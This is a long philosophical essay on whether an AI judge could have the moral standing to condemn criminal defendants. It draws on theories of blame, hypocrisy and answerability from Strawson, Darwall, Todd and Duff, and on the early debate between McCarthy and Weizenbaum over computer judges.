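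Strawson asked who can be blamed, and said little about who may do the blaming. He came closest to this second question when he described how the three kinds of demand are connected. Someone who resented wrongs to himself but never minded wrongs to others would be a "moral solipsist". Strawson thought that any being with one or two of these attitudes fully developed, and no trace of the rest, would be far below or far above common humanity, "a moral idiot or a saint". An AI judge might be such a being, able to respond to the wrong done to the householder but unable to resent wrongs to itself or feel guilt.

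Strawson tied making moral demands to accepting them, which seems to support the reciprocity requirement. But he traced this connection to human nature and life in human communities, not to logic alone. People who hold others to moral demands nearly always accept such demands themselves. He left open whether something that isn't human could make moral demands without accepting any.

### What a demand presupposes

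Stephen Darwall built a theory of morality on demands in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall 2007) illustrates the theory with a man standing on a woman's foot. She could get him to see that she is in pain and that pain is bad. That would give him a reason to move, but anyone else who could shift his foot would have the same reason. Or she could demand that he get off, and so claim the authority to make that demand. If he accepts that she has this authority, he also accepts that she may complain if he stays. Darwall calls the reason her demand gives him a second-personal reason, because it would not exist without authority between people.

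Darwall defines four notions in terms of one another: practical authority, valid demand, second-personal reason, and responsibility to someone. Person A has practical authority over person B if B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for complying. A demand is valid if it falls within such authority. Darwall thinks that premises containing none of these notions cannot yield a conclusion that contains one.

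Standing to blame is separate from truth. It may be true that the burglar took the ring, that the householder was miserable without it and that a conviction would deter other burglars, but these claims do not establish who may hold him to account without a further premise about authority. A perfect record of accuracy does not supply that premise, whether the record belongs to a machine or to Judge Hercules.

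Darwall also imagines a person who never steps on anyone's feet and treats the rule against it as supremely important, but who denies that anyone may demand that he keep it. According to Darwall, this person could not consistently believe that other people have a right not to have their feet stepped on, or that he is morally obligated to avoid doing so. An engineer could presumably build a machine that likewise kept every rule without recognising anyone's authority to demand that it do so.

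The theory's most ambitious argument is that anyone who makes a demand must treat the other person as an equal. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* sets out the steps and calls the full version very difficult. Someone who makes a demand claims the authority to hold the other person to it. She also assumes that he can comply because he recognises that authority, and not only out of fear. For that, he must be able to see the demand as one he could justifiably make of himself. The authority behind it must therefore be one that they share as free and rational agents. Even a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups relies on this shared authority.

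If this is right, a judge who condemns the burglar has to treat him as someone who could make the same demand of the judge. That comes close to the reciprocity requirement, but it doesn't exclude machines as such. Darwall's members are free and rational agents who can make and acknowledge demands, so a machine that could do this would be a member whatever it was made of. The argument also doesn't require the judge to have similar stakes, because a judge can be open to a demand without having two years of liberty to lose.

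The reviewer doubts that everyone has to take up this standpoint. Darwall allows for a "naïve practical reasoner", who acts only to bring about good states of affairs, but thinks this agent fails to appreciate something. The reviewer wonders why it isn't simply a different form of agent, just as an oak's inability to move about does not make it a defective animal. On that view, a machine that convicted burglars purely to reduce burglary would not be making a mistake. But it would not be holding them to anything either, so the objection does not give it standing to condemn them.

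### Hypocrisy, complicity and meddling

Darwall's theory explains why a blamer needs authority, while G. A. Cohen was interested in how people who might seem to have that authority can lose it. His *Casting the First Stone* (2006) begins with a remark by Zvi Shtauber, then Israel's ambassador to Britain, that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen could accept this and still argue that Israel was badly placed to condemn Palestinian terrorism.

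Cohen distinguishes two ways of challenging a critic's standing. The first, "Look who's talking", is the charge of hypocrisy. In Cohen's childhood example, Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing a night at the club, and Goldstein points out that Shapiro missed two the week before. The second, "You're involved in it yourself", is the charge of complicity, and applies to a critic who ordered the act, asked for it, supplied the means or left no reasonable alternative. Such charges are easy to turn back on the person who makes them. *Casting the first stone*, a later article that borrows its title from Cohen, argues that Cohen had no standing to condemn Israel because the condemnation was ungrounded and angry.

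Meddling is a different fault from hypocrisy. In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, the philosopher Patrick Todd describes Ian, who keeps interrupting his partner Ira, and two friends, Keegan and Julius, who might blame him for it. Ian can tell either friend to mind his own business. Keegan interrupts his own partners too, so Ian can also ask him who he is to blame anyone for it. Julius doesn't, so he may be quietly indignant, and his only mistake would be saying so. Todd thinks Keegan isn't entitled even to the indignation. He therefore argues that a person needs standing with morality to feel blame, and standing with the particular person to express it. A guilty verdict is a public act, so a judge would seem to need both.

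R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocritical blame offends against the equal standing of persons. On his account, everyone has an interest in being protected from the opprobrium that comes with blame, and people forfeit that protection when they treat others badly. A liar who blames another liar acts as if only the other had forfeited it, and so puts his own interests above the other's. Wallace held that blaming someone commits the blamer to examining his own conduct and to giving up his own protection for offences of the same kind.

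Todd objects that hypocritical blame seems just as bad when the blamer keeps it private, although private blame exposes nobody to opprobrium. It also seems bad when its target is a villain in a television series, to whom nobody could owe anything. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends explanations like Wallace's against three challenges, including one about private blame. Either way, the objection matters less for courts, since they convict real people in public.

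Todd proposes that a lack of commitment to the values that condemn the act is what removes standing to blame in cases of hypocrisy and complicity. Suppose two commanders at a Nazi death camp each order a soldier to check the fence and sound the alarm if prisoners are escaping. In each case the soldier obeys and the prisoners die. One commander believes in the camp. The other secretly works against it and picked his soldier because he seemed the most likely to let the prisoners go. Only the second commander can blame his soldier for obeying, though both gave the order. If Todd is right about the case, involvement alone does not remove standing.

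Matt King disagrees, and gives the example of a man who takes a dieting friend to a restaurant beside an excellent ice cream shop and then scolds him for giving in. King thinks the man may have done nothing wrong and still be in no position to scold. Todd replies that the choice of restaurant shows how little the man cares about his friend's diet. The disagreement matters for machines because, if King is right, a judge could lose standing by being involved, even innocently.

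Todd uses an example of three shopkeepers to show why he looks at commitment and not at records. All are furious that someone has shoplifted from them. Simon steals from other shops himself. Sebastian has set out to steal several times, but his car broke down or the shop was shut. Samuel has never tried, because he has no car and there is nothing worth robbing within walking distance, which he regrets. Only Simon has stolen anything, but Todd argues that none of the three is entitled to his indignation, because luck cannot make a difference to moral standing.

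### Bell's doubt

In a 2013 critique, Macalester Bell lists four conditions that philosophers had placed on blamers: the wrong must be their business, they must be contemporaries of the wrongdoer, and they must be neither hypocrites nor accomplices. Bell denies that failing any of these conditions takes away a person's standing to blame. By blaming, even a hypocrite can tell a wrongdoer something true, push him to change or stand up for the person he hurt. If a thief tells a burglar that taking a widow's ring was rotten, the burglar may do well to listen, though the thief also deserves criticism for his own conduct.

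If Bell is right, a sound condemnation is apt whoever or whatever makes it. The case against AI judges would then fail, because its first premise is that a judge needs standing as well as accuracy.

An anonymous reader of Todd's article similarly said that the only thing wrong with Keegan's indignation was that he felt none towards himself. Todd answers with the example of a colleague who is always late with emails and never reproaches himself for it. That is annoying, but it is more annoying when he complains that someone else's reply is late. Todd concludes that the complaint is a further wrong. Bell could say that the complaint only makes the old fault harder to ignore, and the example does not seem to settle which of them is right.

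Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller reply more systematically that the right to blame rests on the equality of persons. On their view, people who are disposed to blame others but not themselves for the same things implicitly reject that equality, and so forfeit the right. This explains why hypocrites lose the right to blame and don't merely behave badly. But a sceptic need not grant that there is a right to blame based on equality. Others defend only the rule against meddling, partly because outsiders often don't know the circumstances, an objection that wouldn't apply to a well-informed machine.

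Reis-Dennis (2025) argues in *Blame's Topography* that philosophers seeking a general theory of blame have conflated emotions that work differently, and so have arrived at misleading rules about who may blame. The point seems fair for the burglary, where the householder resents a wrong done to her and a juror at most feels indignant on her behalf. There is no obvious reason why both should have to meet the same conditions before blaming the burglar.

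### Losing standing and never having had it

Hypocrites and accomplices had standing to blame and lost it, whereas the usual complaint about an AI judge is that it never had any. These two problems have different remedies.

A person who has lost the standing to blame can regain it. Todd discusses Paul, who at 25 left his wife and baby to travel the world, later returned to them, and at 45 is a devoted father. Paul is indignant when he hears that another young man has done the same. Todd thinks Paul is entitled to his indignation because he now holds the values that the young man violated, although he can't claim to find such behaviour incomprehensible. People also usually lose standing for only one kind of wrong, so a shoplifter can still blame a murderer. When a blamer lacks standing, the person blamed has a complaint against them, and the blamer has done something to deserve that complaint.

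Someone who never had standing to blame cannot gain it by reforming, because he did nothing wrong to lose it. A stranger who overhears Ian on a train, for example, would need a new relationship with Ian to have the standing of a close friend. If somebody appointed the stranger to judge Ian anyway, Ian's complaint would be against whoever made the appointment.

Suppose a saint who has never wronged anyone sits on the burglar's jury. Nobody could rightly accuse her of hypocrisy or complicity. In John's Gospel, Jesus tells a crowd about to stone an adulterous woman that whoever is without sin may throw the first stone. Todd, in *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, notes that if this means only the sinless may condemn, none of us may. The saint would be the exception. She also meets the reciprocity requirement, because others could judge her even if they have never had cause to. Even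 if she were so good that she could not do wrong, people could still accuse her by mistake, and she would owe them an answer. So if a machine fails the requirement, the reason must be that nobody could call it to account, not that it never does wrong.

Another juror might be a clever psychopath, who knows the moral rules and weighs the evidence well but cares about neither the householder nor the burglar. Courts send psychopaths to prison, so he is as exposed to punishment for burglary as anyone else in the room. On Todd's account he has no standing, because he is not committed to the values he applies. Strawson would say that someone wholly without moral sense is not, to that extent, a member of the moral community. The Prindle Institute (2022) reports that others think psychopaths can be responsible as long as they can understand moral claims. Even then, it would be hard to take this juror's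 condemnation as anything but a performance. He is not a counterexample to the reciprocity requirement, which does not treat exposure to punishment as sufficient for standing. But his case suggests that people want something other than exposure from a judge.

Suppose a wise alien has watched human life for centuries and cares about honesty and harm as decent people do. No human court could punish it, but it listens to criticism and apologises when it has been unfair. If it told the burglar that he had behaved badly, "You can't go to prison" would be a poor reply. On Darwall's theory the alien is a fellow member of the moral community, because it makes demands and acknowledges them. It could not send the burglar to prison, but neither could a judge from another country, who has no authority in the burglar's. A woman with a week to live would not live to serve a prison sentence either, and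 nobody thinks she has therefore lost the right to blame. Both cases count against requiring blamers to face comparable stakes, but not against requiring them to be answerable.

### The cleanest judge

A machine that had only ever heard cases would have committed no burglaries and deserted no children. A burglar could not discredit its condemnation by replying "Look who's talking", and "Let's see you do better!" would be an even weaker reply, because the machine does behave better. By the tests that Cohen made familiar, the machine might be the least compromised judge of all.

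Todd finds the same pattern when the judge is God. If God blames a man for stealing a bicycle, the man might object that God was involved, having given him the means and done nothing to stop him. He can hardly object that God has stolen bicycles too. Todd argues that God could have standing even if he determines everything people do, provided that people can be responsible in a determined world. *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* replies that in such a world sinners might deserve punishment without God being entitled to punish them. The dispute is about what God has done to bring the sin about, not whether anyone could judge God.

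Some AI judges might lack standing to blame because they were complicit. If a burglar had asked a chatbot how to open a sash window, and the AI judge ran on the same model, he could fairly object that it had helped him. But a court could avoid this by using another system, just as it would replace a juror who had sold him a crowbar. The objection that an AI judge is meddling is weak if an appointment can make a case its business, as a summons does for a juror who has never met the accused. Whether a state has the standing to make such appointments is a separate question.

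The replies to Bell do not give a reason to exclude the machine either. Todd's objection to the late colleague and Fritz and Miller's objection to the hypocrite both depend on the blamer excusing in himself what he blames in others. The machine makes no such exception, so someone could accept both replies and still have no objection to the machine blaming people.

Todd's test of commitment is harder for a machine to pass, because a clean record is not enough. Samuel has a clean record because he has no car, and the machine has one because it has no hands and no use for jewellery, so neither record shows commitment. Todd holds that to be committed to a value, one must at least endorse it as genuine and have some motivation to act on it. If no machine could do this, then no machine has standing, for much the same reason that the psychopath has none. If a machine could, then on Todd's account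 it has the standing to feel blame, supposing that it could feel anything. Either way, its standing does not depend on whether anyone could judge it in turn.

A critic who wants to exclude a committed machine has to add a requirement, either that the judge be a member of the moral community or that it be liable to blame in return. Philosophers sometimes build membership into their accounts. Isserow and Klein, for example, describe moral authority as a kind of standing that a person occupies within a particular moral community. They are explaining how hypocrites undermine that authority, so they can reasonably take the hypocrite's membership for granted. The assumption needs defence only when someone uses the account against a judge whose membership is in doubt.

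Some recent work offers the beginnings of a defence of the membership requirement. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* argues that challenging a blamer's standing starts a dialogue that can bring the two sides to a shared understanding of the wrong. An abstract for the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2025) goes further and proposes that the purpose of blame is to build a shared moral world of "mutually acknowledged responsibilities". If so, a judge with no responsibilities of its own could not take part, which would be a reason to require membership. But this reason applies best to friends and neighbours, and less well to the burglar's jurors, who will never explain themselves to him and whom he will probably never see again.

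The best support for requiring blamers to be open to blame themselves is Wallace's idea that they must give up their own protection from blame. This idea has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a blamer must not claim an exemption that he denies to others. A machine that nobody could blame easily meets this condition, because it claims nothing for itself. On the strong reading, a blamer must actually risk being blamed for similar acts, and the machine fails. Wallace's complaint that hypocrites rate their own interests above other people's supports the weak reading but not the strong one, which just restates the reciprocity requirement.

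A defender of the membership requirement could try to argue for it from Darwall's premises. If the burglar must answer to a judge who answers to no one, authority runs only one way, and he is the judge's subordinate rather than a fellow member. This explains why the saint and the alien may blame him, since both would answer if he challenged them. The argument would exclude a machine that answered to nobody, but not one that could be held to the demands it makes, as others are. It also doesn't support a requirement of comparable stakes, which remains an assumption in this debate.

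Even a machine that was accountable to nobody might escape this objection if it only applied the authority of the burglar's fellow citizens and they were accountable for its verdicts. The burglar would then be subordinate only to a body of citizens to which he belongs.

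## When the state may condemn: the criminal trial as a calling to account

A criminal court claims to act in the citizens' name, so the standing to condemn that matters may be theirs rather than the judge's. Antony Duff has studied what a court does in this role for some forty years. In *Trials and Punishments* (1991, first published 1986), he argued that the traditional defences of punishment, as deterrence or as retribution, both fail, and proposed that punishment is an attempt to communicate with a wrongdoer and bring her to repent. Nobody can repent on another person's behalf, so the theory requires an offender who can understand the message and respond to it. This communication begins at the trial.

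### Answering to a charge and answering for a crime

*Answering for Crime* (2007) separates answerability from liability. Someone who is answerable has to explain what he did, and is liable to blame or punishment only if the explanation is not good enough. A man who breaks a window to reach a child in a burning house has to explain why he broke it, but he is not liable because his explanation is good enough.

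The trial follows the same order, according to Duff's *What's so special about the criminal trial?* (2023). The burglar first answers to the charge by pleading guilty or not guilty. He need not say more at this stage, because the prosecution has to prove its case. Once the jury has heard about the fingerprints, the neighbour and the pawnbroker, he has a case to answer. He can dispute the evidence or offer a defence, for instance that someone had threatened to hurt his daughter unless he did it. If he has no good answer, the court convicts him. On Duff's account, the court then claims both that he committed the burglary and that he had a fair chance to clear himself and failed to do so.

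Duff tests this account on a guilty man who is convicted without a lawyer or time to prepare. Duff thinks the conviction wrongs him, because a man cannot fail to answer a charge if nobody gave him the chance. The conviction is therefore unjustified even if no possible answer would have helped. Instrumentalists, who think the purpose of a trial is to reach a true verdict, have to say that the conviction does him no wrong, since his procedural rights exist to prevent mistaken convictions and this one is correct.

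The law on unfitness to plead gives Duff some support. Suppose the burglar was sane when he took the ring but has since suffered a brain injury and cannot follow the proceedings. In many legal systems he cannot stand trial. A jury may still hear the evidence and find that he "did the act", and the court may then send him to hospital or put him under supervision, but it may not convict him. Duff thinks a conviction would be a travesty because the burglar could not understand the censure it expresses. The hearing is meant to establish the truth and can lead to the burglar losing his liberty, but it does not condemn him. An accurate AI judge could presumably run it as well as a jury does.

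This shows how the law treats a conviction, though an instrumentalist could reply that this treatment is sentimental. Real courts often fall short of the theory. Duff (2018), in *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, concedes that plea bargaining turns the guilty plea into a formal move in a game. American defendants can even enter an "Alford plea", pleading guilty while continuing to deny guilt.

### Why it matters who is asking

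Nothing so far excludes an AI judge, since a machine could take the burglar's plea, hear his defence and weigh it carefully. The judge's identity matters because people always answer to someone in particular. In Duff's example, a man who fails to turn up for a drink with a friend owes an explanation to the friend, and perhaps to their circle, but can tell a stranger that it is none of her business. Burglary, by contrast, is what Duff calls a public wrong, and the burglar answers for it to his fellow citizens.

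Imagine that a Norwegian court obtains the police file on a burglary in Leeds. The burglar is English and has never been to Norway. The court invites him to respond, hears nothing, and finds him guilty on facts that are all true. On Duff's theory, to convict someone is partly to assert that he failed to give an answer he owed. The burglar owed the Norwegians no answer, so his silence was not such a failure. The court has formed a well-informed opinion of him, but it has not held him to account.

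Duff also places conditions on those who call a defendant to account. They must treat him with respect, listen seriously to his answer and be ready to answer to him in turn. Listening seriously includes being open to persuasion, which requires some idea of what a good answer would be. These conditions apply because asking a person for reasons means treating him as a responsible agent, who could ask for reasons too. Duff suggests that parents may give young children orders without explaining them partly because young children are not yet responsible agents.

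This is the reciprocity requirement with a reason given for it, but without the demand for comparable stakes. The duty also falls on whoever is calling the defendant to account, which for Duff is the political community, not the court.

### "You cannot try me"

A defence answers the charge, whereas a bar to trial, such as unfitness to plead or diplomatic immunity, means that even a guilty defendant does not have to answer it, at least not to this court. Duff argues that entrapment is also a bar to trial. If a police officer talks a man into a burglary, the man has still done wrong and may have no excuse, but the state lacks the standing to call him to account because its own officer persuaded him to do it.

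Some bars to trial arise from how the defendant reached the court. In the 1990s the House of Lords held that English courts could refuse to try a man because the police had ignored the extradition rules when bringing him back to the country. The United States Supreme Court, by contrast, had recently allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor whom kidnappers had brought across the border at the instigation of American agents.

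English judges can now halt a prosecution on two grounds: that a fair trial is impossible, or that trying this person in these circumstances would offend the court's sense of justice and propriety. *Abuse of Process*, a guide from the London barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes these grounds from a judgment by Lord Dyson. The guide is about prosecutors who promise not to prosecute and then break that promise after the defendant has relied on it. The second ground can apply even when the evidence is excellent and the trial would be fair, so it is hard to explain as a safeguard against error. It could still have a practical purpose, since police have a reason to act properly if they know a court may throw out the case.

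An objection to an AI judge would be less drastic than any of these bars to trial. A successful bar usually ends the case, so a guilty person may go free. A burglar who objected to an AI judge would only be asking for a different judge, much as he might object to a juror who was the victim's cousin, and citizens could still try him.

### The defendant whom the state has failed

Suppose the burglar grew up on an estate where the school could not keep its teachers, the police rarely came when people called, and the only steady work was illegal. The council moved his family four times in six years. He knew burglary was wrong and could have stayed at home that night, so he has no excuse. Duff has argued since 2001 that the burglar may still refuse to answer to fellow citizens who have never treated him as one of them. Duff accepts that a state that loses standing in this way loses it for every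 crime, including murder.

Victor Tadros reached a similar conclusion in 2009 using a different argument, based on complicity. Unjust poverty makes crime more likely, he argued, so a state that keeps people in it shares responsibility for the resulting crimes. Gary Watson defended a version of the claim in 2015. In the abstract of his talk *A Moral Predicament in the Criminal Law*, he says that victims of severe injustice are understandably alienated from the main political institutions and are not unreasonable to challenge their authority.

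It is a predicament because letting the burglar go is also unjust. The householder may well live on the same estate, and the state has failed her too. Watson and Tadros both think a trial can be permissible overall even if it wrongs the defendant. Watson, among others, thinks the state may then have to acknowledge publicly what it has done to him. *Injustice and the Right to Punish* (Duus-Otterström and Kelly, 2025) describes two common assumptions in the debate: that unjust states keep some right to punish where basic order depends on it, and that only reform can remove the moral tension.

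In *Who's Still Standing?* (2006), a comment on Duff, Matt Matravers asked how far the loss of standing spreads. If a state loses standing because it does not care enough about the values it enforces, that is a fact about the state, not the defendant, so a banker who grew up with every advantage and then robbed her clients could also say "you cannot try me." Yost (2024) raises a similar difficulty about advantaged offenders. He agrees that something is wrong when Florida punishes Jackson, a young offender with mental health problems that the state had neglected, just as it would punish someone who had received good care. But he doubts that hypocrisy or complicity explains it.

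Tadros's argument allows the reply that, if standing comes in degrees, the state might be a hypocrite towards both offenders but an accomplice only to the burglar, and that complicity could give the burglar a much stronger complaint. Duff's own argument fits the contrast better, because it starts from how the citizens have treated this defendant, and they have treated the banker very well. Duff (2024), in *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility*, also says that even a political community that has treated such offenders unjustly can keep its standing, provided it is ready to answer to them for those injustices. That might mean a public inquiry into the estate, or compensation.

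If the state has lost its standing to condemn a burglar because the people it represents neglected him, replacing the judge with a machine would not restore that standing. The machine has never neglected anyone, but it would judge him on behalf of those same people, and his complaint is against them.

### Spokesperson and Rowdy

*In Their Name* (Ray, 2025) is about whether a representative's own faults matter. In Ray's example, Rowdy throws a party, and his guests trespass on a neighbour's land and break her fence. The community's elected representative, Spokesperson, suspends some of his privileges and demands that he make amends. Spokesperson has little regard for the noise rules herself, and she encouraged Rowdy to have the party and lent him the sound system. If she were blaming him on her own behalf, he could tell her to look who's talking. But she is speaking for the neighbour and the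 community, most of whom have never disturbed anyone, so Ray thinks the retort does not apply.

If Ray is right, a state does not lose its standing to try the burglar through hypocrisy alone, as long as it really acts in the citizens' name. Defenders of the deprived defendant could reply that the citizens have lost their standing too, and that the state therefore has none to exercise for them. In the first of two versions of this reply that Ray considers, the citizens lose their standing as a body. Ray objects that a citizenry is more like the passengers in a train carriage than like a company, because it cannot make decisions except through the state, and nobody can call it to account as something separate from its members.

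On the second version, the state's standing depends on that of individual citizens. Ray's typical citizen is Jane, who knows something about her country's injustices and does less than she should about them. Jane sees Sally, who is poor, beat someone up and steal the victim's purse, and later tells Sally that she should be ashamed. It would be odd for Sally to reply "Look who's talking!" Ray allows that the reply might be fair if Jane were complaining of petty theft or vandalism, and concludes that injustice deprives a state, at most, of its standing to condemn minor offences. The burglar might therefore have a complaint that a murderer from the same estate would not.

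The argument depends on an intuition about Jane and the assumption that most citizens are bystanders like her rather than active supporters of injustice. It also raises a problem for Duff that Ray doesn't discuss. If a citizenry is too loose a group to do wrong or to answer for it, it is hard to see how it could be ready to answer to the burglar, as Duff requires. Officials and institutions would have to answer on its behalf.

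### Guests, and crimes against humanity

A tourist who commits a burglary in Leeds is not a fellow citizen of the people who try her. Duff treats visitors like her as guests, whom the law protects while they are in the country and who answer to their hosts for breaking it. This works well for a tourist but less well for someone who has lived in the country for thirty years without being allowed to become a citizen, and who might reasonably object that guests have a home elsewhere to return to.

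International crimes stretch the idea of a community much further. At the International Criminal Court in The Hague, judges from three continents may try a militia leader whose country none of them has ever visited. Duff holds that the leader must answer to humanity. On this view, to try someone for crimes against humanity is to treat him as a human being rather than a monster, and to insist that he can be called to account "to and by" his fellows.

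Humanity has no parliament and no shared law of theft, and most people will never hear of the case. People are also not equally answerable to the International Criminal Court. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it, so a defendant from a small country that has joined can complain that citizens of the most powerful countries are much less likely to appear there. This is a serious complaint by Duff's own standard of reciprocity, although it concerns whom the court can try rather than who its judges are.

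If such a loose community is enough, the judges don't need much in common with the defendant. Duff writes of fellow human beings, which would exclude the wise alien of the previous section as well as any machine. But his reason is that the defendant can answer for what he did, and that reason doesn't depend on the questioner's species. In a note in *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, Duff contrasts his view of everyday blame with that of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who bases blame on the concern that we all ideally have for other rational beings. Scanlon's community is not obviously limited to humans.

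### Punishment without condemnation

A deterrence theorist can deny that the state needs standing to punish. On this view, criminal law exists to prevent harm, and punishment is justified if it does that without excessive suffering or expense, under rules published in advance, and after a procedure that protects the innocent. Nobody asks whether a quarantine officer has the standing to quarantine people, and a judge would need no more standing than the officer.

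Lacey and Pickard (2020) make a related reply to the argument about deprived defendants. They accept that a state which leaves people in poverty that makes crime more likely is arguably implicated in their crimes. But they see criminal law as a way of regulating harmful conduct, so the state doesn't need standing to blame and cannot lose it. Kelly (2018), in *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice*, also wants to justify punishment without moral condemnation. She argues that courts do not and should not base sanctions on what each offender morally deserves, and that a system that protects people's rights might still be entitled to impose burdens on those who break the law.

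If they are right, the case against AI judges loses its first premise, because a court that does not condemn does not need the standing to condemn. A machine could sentence the burglar to two years, and he would have no complaint about who decided it. Anyone who wants the state to condemn offenders has more to justify. *Authority of Moral Oversight* argues that a state that sets out to censure wrongdoing claims an ambitious kind of authority, and that its legitimacy then depends on justifying that claim.

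Deterrence theorists have trouble explaining why a man who suffered a brain injury after committing a burglary should not be tried. Convicting him would deter other burglars as effectively as convicting anyone else, and the proof may be conclusive, yet few people would want him put on trial. A court concerned only with prevention would also have to stop speaking of guilt, and a householder who wanted someone to say she had been wronged might feel that the court had treated the burglary as merely a fault to be fixed.

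Even if punishment does not condemn, it may still matter who punishes. Duus-Otterström and Kelly are wary of letting a state impose even useful suffering on people it has seriously disadvantaged, and they hold that whether punishment is permissible depends partly on who inflicts it.

A person can also be condemned without being punished. According to the interview in The Art of Crime, the value of calling a wrongdoer to account doesn't depend on any punishment that follows. A legal system could therefore leave the verdict to a jury and let a machine set the sentence, or let a machine establish the facts and ask a jury whether to condemn. The objection from standing would apply to the sentencing machine only if setting a sentence is itself a way of condemning, as it may be when the sentence's length expresses how bad the crime was.

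### Could a machine be a mouthpiece?

In England, the Theft Act 1968 makes burglary a crime. Citizens, through their representatives, use the Act to condemn burglary, and Duff holds that they speak in their own voice through the criminal law. Nobody objects that the Act has never been tempted to steal and cannot be imprisoned. If a text can express citizens' condemnation, perhaps a machine can too.

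Ray's case seems to help the argument for an AI judge. Rowdy's complaint against Spokesperson fails because Spokesperson is carrying out a role that the community gave her. Ray's test is whether the representative's decision reasonably interprets what the citizens' rights and duties require, and an AI judge as accurate as a jury would usually pass it. But Spokesperson is also a member of the community, and Ray says that she has a case of her own to answer there. The story shows that a representative's faults need not carry over to the people she represents, but it was not designed to show that something that answers to nobody can be a representative.

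Outsiders sometimes condemn on a community's behalf. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a London court made up mainly of British judges, has long heard final criminal appeals from Caribbean countries. If every judge had to be a fellow citizen, all the convictions it upheld would be defective, which is hard to believe. Still, several of those countries have replaced it with a regional court, partly because they wanted judges of their own. A foreign judge can explain herself to the defendant and be ashamed of a bad decision. Her example therefore supports relaxing the membership condition, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could take her place.

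The comparison with a statute fails in two ways. Parliament settled the words of the Theft Act before anyone applied them, so the citizens' representatives knew what they were saying, but nobody has settled the words of the burglar's verdict before his trial. And if citizens vote to condemn whomever the machine finds guilty, they condemn the burglar without knowing that he exists. A defender of the machine can answer that citizens who trust a jury do the same, since most of them never hear of the burglar, whoever tries him.

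That answer is a good one about speaking, but a court, unlike a statute, also has to listen. When the burglar tells the jury about the threat to his daughter, twelve of the people he answers to hear him and could change their minds. If he tells the machine instead, it may weigh his story more carefully than they would, but none of the people he answers to has heard it. On Duff's theory he has a right to answer to his fellow citizens, which is different from a right to have his answer assessed accurately.

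People do delegate listening. When a minister sends an official to hear a village's objections to a new road, the villagers accept this because the official will report to someone who can still change the route. An AI judge could work the same way if its verdict were provisional and the burglar could insist that a panel of citizens hear him before it became a conviction. The machine would not have to be anyone's peer, because the panel would do the condemning. But the panel would need the time and confidence to disagree with a judge known to be more accurate than they were. If they merely approved the machine's verdict, the burglar would be no better off.

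## First arguments and laws on computer judges, 1976 to 2018

The first people to argue about computer judges were computer scientists. They disagreed about what a judge knows and did not ask whom a defendant should answer to.

### McCarthy's question

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. He answered "nothing", so he thought it proper to try to build machines that decide cases. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that even asking the question was "a monstrous obscenity".

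In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's remarks into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists hoped that such a system could treat several hundred patients an hour, and their enthusiasm provoked him to write the book.

Weizenbaum objected to how a machine comes by its knowledge, not to how intelligent it could become. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he repeated that he saw "no way to put a bound" on a computer's intelligence. But people learn what matters by having a body, growing up among other people and knowing that they will die. Because a machine has a different history, he argued, its intelligence will always be alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs, including judging, however great it becomes. He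 granted that computers could make judicial decisions and might even get some of them right, but his objection applies to the correct decisions too, because he wrote that computers would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

Weizenbaum applied the same test to people. He thought that an American judge, however intelligent and fair-minded, could not sit in a Japanese family court, because the problems that arise in Japanese culture would be alien to him. This suggests that his reason was understanding rather than reciprocity. The American could move to Osaka, marry there and end up before the same court, and on Weizenbaum's view he would still be the wrong judge. But after thirty years in Osaka he might judge Japanese families very well, so Weizenbaum needed to say how much of a shared life is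 enough.

He also seems to have been unsure whether the bar was permanent. He concluded that people "ought not now" to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise. The word "now" suggests that the objection would end if engineers learned how, which conflicts with the idea that a machine's history makes it permanently alien.

McCarthy stood by his question in a hostile review of the book, but amended it to say that we could *eventually* tell a computer what judges know, especially if one person can reliably teach it to another. Much of what a judge knows can be taught this way, including the law of burglary. A childless juror who hears that somebody threatened the burglar's daughter also has to rely partly on what parents have told her. But she has been afraid for someone she loved, and Weizenbaum could say that nobody taught her what that fear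 is like.

Weizenbaum also objected to the effect on the person. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too, and that nobody should lead a patient to regard himself as a mere object. The same worry could apply to a defendant. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, found it hard to apply the underlying principle that it is wrong to treat anyone as less than a whole person, because it is sometimes better to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. Criminal courts also deliberately leave out part of the whole person, for instance when they keep a burglar's earlier convictions from the jury.

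Buchanan, a computer scientist himself, was more interested in the people who use programs. He thought that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is willing to override them. He asked how a program could give its users enough information to accept responsibility for its output. A panel of citizens reviewing a machine's verdict would need the same kind of information.

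### The rule of law without persons

The law professor Anthony D'Amato thought Weizenbaum had ignored the cost of therapy. Most people could not afford a therapist, he argued, so their choice was between a computer and no therapy. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977) admitted that this reply does not apply to courts, where the parties do not pay the judge. His interest in computer judges came from an older question, whether people can ever live under the rule of law rather than the rule of persons.

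D'Amato assumed for the sake of argument that existing law settles every case. A jury or some other body would still find the facts, and someone would type them into a computer. The computer would use multiple regression, a statistical method, to compare them with the facts and outcomes of earlier cases and return a number. A positive number would mean the plaintiff wins, a negative number would mean the defendant wins, and a number near zero would mean the case was close. A higher court might review every result between -0.05 and 0.05. The same facts would always produce the same result, even if one litigant was rich or had flattered the judge.

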